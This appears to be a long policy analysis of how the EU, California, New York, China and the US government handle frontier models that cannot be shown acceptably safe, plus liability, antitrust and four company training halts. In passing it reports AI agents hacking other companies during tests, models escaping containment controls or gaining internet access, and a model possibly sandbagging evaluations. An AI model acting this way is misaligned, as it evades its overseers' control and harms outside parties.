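In most places, a developer that can't show its model is acceptably safe may release it anyway. The European Union comes closest to forbidding this, but it lets the developer judge first whether the risk is acceptable. California and New York require developers to publish their reasoning but don't limit the risk. When the US government stopped a model in June 2026, it relied on export-control law, which contains no test of whether a model is safe.

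### The European Union's rule and who applies it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. The Act also covers companies outside Europe that put their models on the European market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The main duties, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, are to test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't specify how low the risk must be.

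A voluntary code of practice goes further. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company outside the code has to satisfy the European Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's steps for deciding whether a risk is acceptable:

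1. The developer defines measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. It applies them with a safety margin, to allow for tests that miss abilities, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that people get around.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

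Read literally, this rule requires a developer to stop if it can't tell whether the risk is acceptable, because it hasn't determined that the risk is acceptable. The rule covers development and use as well as release, and the safety margin means that ambiguous evidence should count against going ahead.

In practice the rule is only as strict as the developer's own criteria, because the code sets no threshold for acceptable risk and no standard of proof. The developer chooses its risk tiers, applies them, and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. But the developer can normally send it on the day of release, and doesn't have to wait for approval.

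Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to step in after a model's release by demanding documents, testing the model itself and requesting changes. Under *Article 93*, it can ask for safeguards if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". So although the developer has to justify a release beforehand, the Commission needs its own grounds to ask for the model to be restricted or withdrawn afterwards.

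A company that ignores these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the same maximum for the European Commission's fines in general. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it can close a case by making a company's promises binding.

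A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring but, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

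The Act's first real test is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked other companies, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Part of the difficulty may be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, while Article 55 covers risks that stem from development. If the exclusion applies, the EU's strictest rules could fail to cover accidents in internal tests, like the Hugging Face attack.

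*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November. The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

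### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with every new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

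SB 53 doesn't require the risk to be low. A developer could say publicly that it doesn't know whether its new model is dangerous and still release it, as long as its own framework allows this. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a company that misleads the public or breaks its framework, but can't block a release under SB 53.

The duty to follow the framework can still matter because it makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required at the "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Such a law gives companies a reason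 to keep their promises but also to promise less, which they can do by weakening the framework if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The final text, from March 2026, drops the prohibition and follows SB 53 closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

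The states' rules overlap enough with Europe's that one document can serve both. METR (2025) has published a sample framework that marks which passages come from the EU code and which from SB 53. A company that has signed the code may therefore have promised the EU that it will stop in circumstances where California would only ask for an explanation.

### Federal bills and China

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to show that its model is safe. The closest proposal in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced system, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. Developers would have to take the tests, but the bill would not require them to pass. It will lapse in early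 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Dario Amodei's proposals for legislation would go further than the bill.

China requires some AI services to be assessed before release, but mainly for other dangers. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard deals mostly with illegal and politically sensitive content, discrimination and privacy. One of its tests requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. A model could pass and still be very good at finding software flaws. China's voluntary safety framework discusses loss of control but doesn't bar a developer from releasing a model that might cause it.

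| Rules | Must a developer show acceptable risk before release? | Who judges | What follows if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | Yes, by criteria it sets itself | The developer, then the Commission | It must not proceed; the Commission can later order a recall or fine it |
| California's SB 53 | No, but it must publish its assessment | The developer | Nothing, unless it broke its framework or misled the public |
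| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, but it must publish its assessment | The developer | Much the same as in California |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | No, but it must take part in federal tests | The Department of Energy runs the tests | Nothing, if it took part |
| China's registration rules | Yes for harmful content, hardly for catastrophe | The authorities | No public launch |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

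The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model without any of these laws. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that it threatened civil and criminal penalties.

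The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide within hours.

Freifeld reported for Reuters that the letter cited an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use or obtain the models. The letter gave no details. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said that this unlocked "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

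Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed almost all of this. The company had seen the technique uncover only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any special technique. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every developer.

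The two sides also disagreed about the hours before the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to the company said officials had asked it to remove Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

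Later tests support Anthropic on the technical point, though Anthropic ran them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could write such code too, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

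On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted American organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as finding "significant progress". Fable 5 remained unavailable. The more dangerous version came back first, which makes sense only if officials trusted the choice of users more than they trusted the safeguards.

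The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan lists three terms: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

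By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic said that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### What standard of proof the government applied

The regulation behind the letter lets the Commerce Department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. Officials don't have to state a probability, publish evidence or compare the model with others on the market. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said other departments hadn't reviewed it and didn't have to.

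If the jailbreak alone was enough to justify the restriction, the implied standard was close to perfection, and no developer could have met it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. If the real reason was that officials had lost trust in Anthropic, as one told Fox Business, they were judging the company's conduct that Friday afternoon rather than the danger of its model. Other developers couldn't have told from the letter what they had to prove.

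The standard for lifting the order was no clearer. Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The published evidence shows that Anthropic blocked one technique, but it gives little information about undiscovered ones. Similarly, a successful repair to the grounded 737 MAX couldn't rule out other faults. But Boeing's regulators had published the requirements for the repair, and nobody disputed that the original fault was serious.

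A low standard can be reasonable in an emergency. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the government's approach as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. If officials believed that foreign spies could get a cyberweapon that afternoon, waiting for a full investigation would have been dangerous. If they were wrong, the result was 18 days of disruption. The weakness was that the order had no end date and no published test for ending it.

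Export control is also poorly suited to the danger. It governs who receives a technology, but an American criminal with a jailbreak is as dangerous as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to every American without changing its safeguards.

The legal basis is uncertain too. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives a reply but not the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that it thought they didn't already apply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's probable argument strained. A software company with employees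 in Canada sued on 23 June, but the withdrawal a week later gave the government grounds to argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

The order may matter most as a threat. Submitting unreleased models under the June executive order is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. A developer that can't show its model is safe therefore has a strong reason to consult officials before releasing it, even though no American law sets a standard for those officials to apply.

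### Liability after harm

If nobody stops a model and it hurts people, they can sue the developer. In an American negligence case, the injured person has to show that the developer probably failed to take reasonable care and that this failure probably caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947. It requires a precaution if the burden of taking it, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*, or *B* < *P* × *L*.

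Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 million and the developer should have paid for the safeguard. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million and the developer was entitled to go without it. In Karnofsky's grey zone, nobody can show which figure is right. The injured person has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty helps the developer, whereas in a safety case it would count against the developer.

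A developer can't fully defend itself by showing that its rivals were no more careful. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios, although most of the industry didn't supply them either. The relative-risk argument may persuade a company's board, but a court can find that the whole industry was careless.

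Under strict liability, a developer would be liable for harm its AI caused even if it had taken reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Under the most recent Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. The idea is untested, and developers would reply that their models are in common use because hundreds of millions of people use them. Courts have been reluctant to call widespread services such as electricity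 supply abnormally dangerous.

Europeans will soon have an easier route to compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can presume the defect if the company withholds evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

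### How an admission could count against the developer

Suppose a developer writes in a risk report that it cannot show its model's biological risk to be low, but releases the model, and a terrorist then uses it to make a pathogen. American rules of evidence generally allow a company's own statements to be used against it. Victims could use the report to help prove that the harm was foreseeable. The developer would also find it harder to blame everything on the terrorist, because it had predicted this kind of misuse.

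A company's admission that no available safeguard makes it confident of safety could also support a strict liability claim, because the company has nearly said that a danger remains despite reasonable care. A jury could add punitive damages if it decided that the company knowingly ignored a serious danger.

But the admission wouldn't be enough to win the case. Being unable to show that the risk is low doesn't prove that it is high, and the victims would still have to prove that the model made a difference. The same report might help the developer by recording careful tests and the reasons for each decision. If a company improves its safeguards after an accident, federal courts don't allow the improvements as evidence of negligence.

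Companies still have some reason to fear juries. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors over a car whose fuel tank had caught fire in a crash. The victims' lawyers had shown the jury a 1973 memo in which an engineer put the cost of deaths in such fires at $2.40 per car. The judge later cut the total to about $1.2 billion. Kip Viscusi found in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) that mock jurors didn't reward companies for weighing risks against costs, and imposed higher damages on companies that had put a higher value on a life. Anthropic's published "societal cost-benefit test" is the kind of reasoning those jurors disliked.

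It is harder to tell whether this has made AI developers less candid. Anthropic publicly downgraded its earlier assessment of biological risk while it was preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI disclosed that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests, so both companies have published at least some things their lawyers might dislike. But ratings such as "very low but not negligible" are much harder for a court to use than a percentage would be. Scientific uncertainty is enough to explain such wording, so it doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits played a part, and there would be no record of any reports that developers were afraid to write.

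The law also penalizes companies that overstate safety. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and investors can sue a company that conceals important dangers when it sells shares. These rules discourage lies more than silence, and a company can comply by investigating less, so that it has less to disclose.

Existing protections are narrow. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this rule doesn't cover forecasts of risk or bind American courts. American medicine has stronger protections. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to send analyses of their mistakes to approved safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still get their medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a reviewer's frank doubts while keeping test results available to victims.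 Protecting the whole report would be a mistake, because a developer could then shield incriminating evidence by including it in the report.

### When slowing down together looks like collusion

Companies that slow down together because they cannot show acceptable risk face a different kind of lawsuit. On 18 September, days after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. By early December, eleven weeks later, no trial had tested the claim.

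The subscribers first have to show an agreement. American antitrust law allows companies to reach the same decision separately, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that suggest more than parallel conduct. Endorsing an essay is weak evidence of a deal to hold back products. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman promised to copy Anthropic, but only by letting in independent evaluators, which doesn't reduce what customers can buy. Privately exchanging release dates would be much stronger evidence of an agreement.

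If the companies did agree to delay their models, safety might not excuse them under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by saying that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court held that an industry can't justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition is harmful. AI companies could answer that they were setting a common safety standard, which courts treat more leniently, but a joint halt without a standard would be hard to describe that way.

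A voluntary joint halt carries more legal risk than the alternatives, though it might suit companies best if all their safety arguments failed at once. Companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because antitrust law protects joint appeals to the government. They can also usually share safety research, and each can pause on its own.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since an exemption could also shelter talks about prices. But guidance only describes what the government intends to do. It wouldn't prevent customers from suing, and those who win can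 collect three times their losses.

The US Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, supervise their meetings, and give them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. Officials used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A joint slowdown by AI companies might qualify if the president found that it served national defence, and the government would have to approve the terms.

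## What developers and governments have done so far

An American developer that can't show its model is acceptably safe can usually decide for itself whether to stop. Ryan Greenblatt and Holden Karnofsky both predicted that no company would stop for long. The behaviour of OpenAI and Anthropic since July 2026 provides early evidence on whether those predictions are correct.

### Two predictions

In early 2025, Greenblatt predicted that no company would hold back from building AI that beats top experts at nearly everything merely because it lacked a convincing safety case. A company that waited for one might have to wait many years, and by then it would have dropped out of the race. He thought a company would probably carry on even if it believed it was imposing a 5% existential risk on the world every year. If leaders put the risk above 50%, he thought some companies would stop and concentrate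 on warning everyone else.

Greenblatt himself accepts a form of the relative-risk argument, and thinks a company that is notably more careful than its rivals usually shouldn't pause. He also expected careful companies to delay a little for safety and spend a small or moderate share of their resources on it.

In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect any company's safety policy to lead it to pause significantly on its own. He had never counted on such a pause when he helped design these policies, though he didn't think it totally implausible that a few developers far ahead of everyone else might slow down somewhat.

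In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter on pacing within hours of its publication, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). This makes part of Greenblatt's picture out of date. When he wrote, few companies had officially said that slowing down might ever be a good idea, and he saw almost no public interest in coordinating.

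### Four halts in five months

OpenAI has halted work twice, both times after models got past the controls meant to contain them. Anthropic has also halted work twice, once after incidents of its own and once when no incident had occurred.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after its July incidents | Unauthorised actions by its models during cybersecurity tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, and longer for some training environments | Better monitoring and more secure test environments |
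| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | More secure research environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model's limited access to the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | An explanation of the incident, and two independent barriers against a repeat |
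| Anthropic, announced 30 November | A new standard of alignment and security that the company did not yet meet | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security to satisfy the company |

### OpenAI's pauses

The August pause came in stages. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", it also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

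OpenAI kept much of its work going, explaining in *Pacing our model development* that it was not pausing all research, training or products. Smaller training runs continued, and Astra went on sale 16 days after the announcement.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research but gave no figures for them. It estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, so other research had to wait longer.

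Anthropic didn't publicly join in. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic had only said that its risk report didn't require a pause. But anyone comparing the companies in mid-August would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic hadn't slowed down.

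OpenAI's September halt covered a broader range of work but was slightly shorter. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors noticed the problem within 15 minutes, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Earlier that month, Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The halt on 20 September, however, applied only to OpenAI's own models, and by the end of the month Google had a new top model, Gemini 4 Argon.

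### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic paused only some of its AI training over the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had resumed most reinforcement learning by 1 September, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring tools.

Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. According to Nolan, the engineers had started moving in April, so the July incidents can't fully explain these changes.

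The November delay is different because Anthropic wasn't reacting to an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

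Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some, but far from all, of the delay.

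The 14-day wait is a separate experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the wait applies to each new model that "advances the frontier" and covers only research meant to make later models more capable. Safety researchers can presumably use the new model immediately.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks now might be worth about twelve weeks of last year's progress. But if Lifland is right that a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities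 by only a few days when other research continues, Anthropic is giving up much less than the length of the delay suggests.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be so egregious that somebody would blow the whistle. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check if the company let them see when it had planned to start the run and what it used its chips for instead.

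OpenAI responded the day the delay became public by proposing shared limits, but it didn't announce a matching delay. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept updating their models frequently.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

OpenAI was the first leading laboratory to reveal a training pause and Anthropic was the second, by Nolan's count in early September. Meta had disclosed in August that a model it was developing hacked another company's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). So an incident doesn't always lead to a public announcement of a pause.

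The lack of a convincing safety argument may still lead a developer to pause privately. Anthropic revealed its summer pause only after most of the affected training had resumed, and Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer could have stopped work and restarted it without telling anyone. The leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI have endorsed a slower pace, but their endorsements don't show whether either company has delayed a training run. When Google held back Gemini 4 Argon, it limited access to a model it had already built.

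### What governments have done

The US government has acted quickly when officials saw a specific security threat. In June it used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. An executive order that month created a voluntary system in which agencies will use classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Developers can then give officials access to these models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets them.

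The system concerns release, so it wouldn't have required any of the four halts in training. Officials also seem to have played little part in OpenAI's decision to slow Astra's release. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration".

President Trump has rejected general rules. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Opposing general rules is compatible with acting on specific threats. When a foreign spy might get hold of a cyberweapon, officials have a named threat, an agency responsible for it and a legal power to use, but they have none of these when a developer simply can't show that its model is safe. A developer that can't make a convincing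 safety case can therefore expect the federal government to leave it alone until someone identifies a particular danger.

The administration favours some voluntary oversight. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Congress may want more. Lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift. But a kill switch, if that is what the bill would require, would be most useful after something had gone wrong. Europe's first investigation under the AI Act also followed incidents, although the Act's rules are supposed to apply before any incident occurs.

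### An incident or a missing argument?

Three of the four halts followed incidents, which suggests that companies stop when something visibly goes wrong. But an incident can also refute a safety argument. A developer that trains a dangerous model in a sealed environment is relying on a control argument, and a breakout indisputably refutes it. OpenAI had been embarrassed and had also lost a safety argument. The predictions depend on whether it would have stopped if a reviewer had quietly pointed out the same weakness.

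In May, METR criticized Anthropic's February rating for automated research. There was no incident, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 32 days later. Anthropic had some grounds for going ahead, since METR had not found that the risk was high and Anthropic had issued a newer risk assessment by then. Still, METR's criticism did not stop the release, while an incident two months later did stop some training.

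Astra is the best evidence that a company will stop work because its own policy requires it, which Karnofsky had not expected to happen on a significant scale. After the tests that worried OpenAI on 7 August, the company could no longer make an inability argument, and it stopped some work because its Preparedness Framework had committed it to act at that threshold. The tests had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and Fortune reported that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It is debatable whether the stoppage was significant, because the work could restart once it met OpenAI's security requirements, OpenAI judged whether it did, and the model was on sale within a month.

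Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence that a company would stop solely because it lacked a safety argument, since there was no incident and apparently no rule that required the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone had put the chance that Anthropic was such a company at 10%. If such a company would announce a delay like this half the time, and an ordinary competitor would do so a tenth of the time because it suited its schedule or image, that estimate should rise to about 36%. The halts after incidents should change the estimate much less, because either kind of company would probably stop after its models had broken into someone else's systems.

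None of this refutes Greenblatt's prediction, because he expected some short delays and was predicting what companies would do with much stronger AI. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, and Anthropic's delay is at least 42 days. If a convincing replacement took three years to produce, 42 days would be less than 4% of that time.

The four halts cast doubt on an assumption behind both predictions, that a pause mainly hurts the company that pauses. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. A short pause may help a company keep its staff and reassure its investors, so there is good reason to expect more of them. But because of those benefits, a company's willingness to pause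 briefly does not show that it would accept a long pause if that meant losing the lead.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing has no fixed length and means giving developers "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety. On that view, 25 days could be sufficient. But at both companies, the people who decided when to restart had a strong interest in doing so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that ad hoc decisions to slow down aren't enough.

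### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test of Karnofsky's and Greenblatt's predictions would require a developer ready to train or release a valuable model, at least one serious rival that was carrying on, and no recent incident. The developer's only obstacle would be that outside reviewers had examined its safety argument and found it unconvincing. If the developer waited until the reviewers changed their minds, even after the rival had overtaken it, Karnofsky's prediction would be wrong and Greenblatt's would look much weaker. To refute Greenblatt's prediction fully, the model would have to be as capable as the ones he had in mind. If the developer went ahead anyway or replaced the reviewers, both predictions would have been right in this case.

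OpenAI has adopted a rule that could test whether a developer will hold back a model when the safety evidence is inadequate. According to 日本時事新聞, the safeguards OpenAI described in November require a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI can halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The reviewers are internal, so a refusal would be most informative if outside assessors had seen the same evidence.

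The next date to watch is January 2027, when Anthropic is due either to start pretraining its next model or to extend the delay. Starting on time would reveal little about whether Anthropic would hold off without a convincing safety argument, since it may have met its standard. A start would be more informative if Anthropic published that standard beforehand and let METR report whether the company had met it. If Anthropic instead extended the delay by several months while OpenAI and Google kept training, that would be the strongest evidence yet that a leading developer will stop because it can't show that going ahead is safe.
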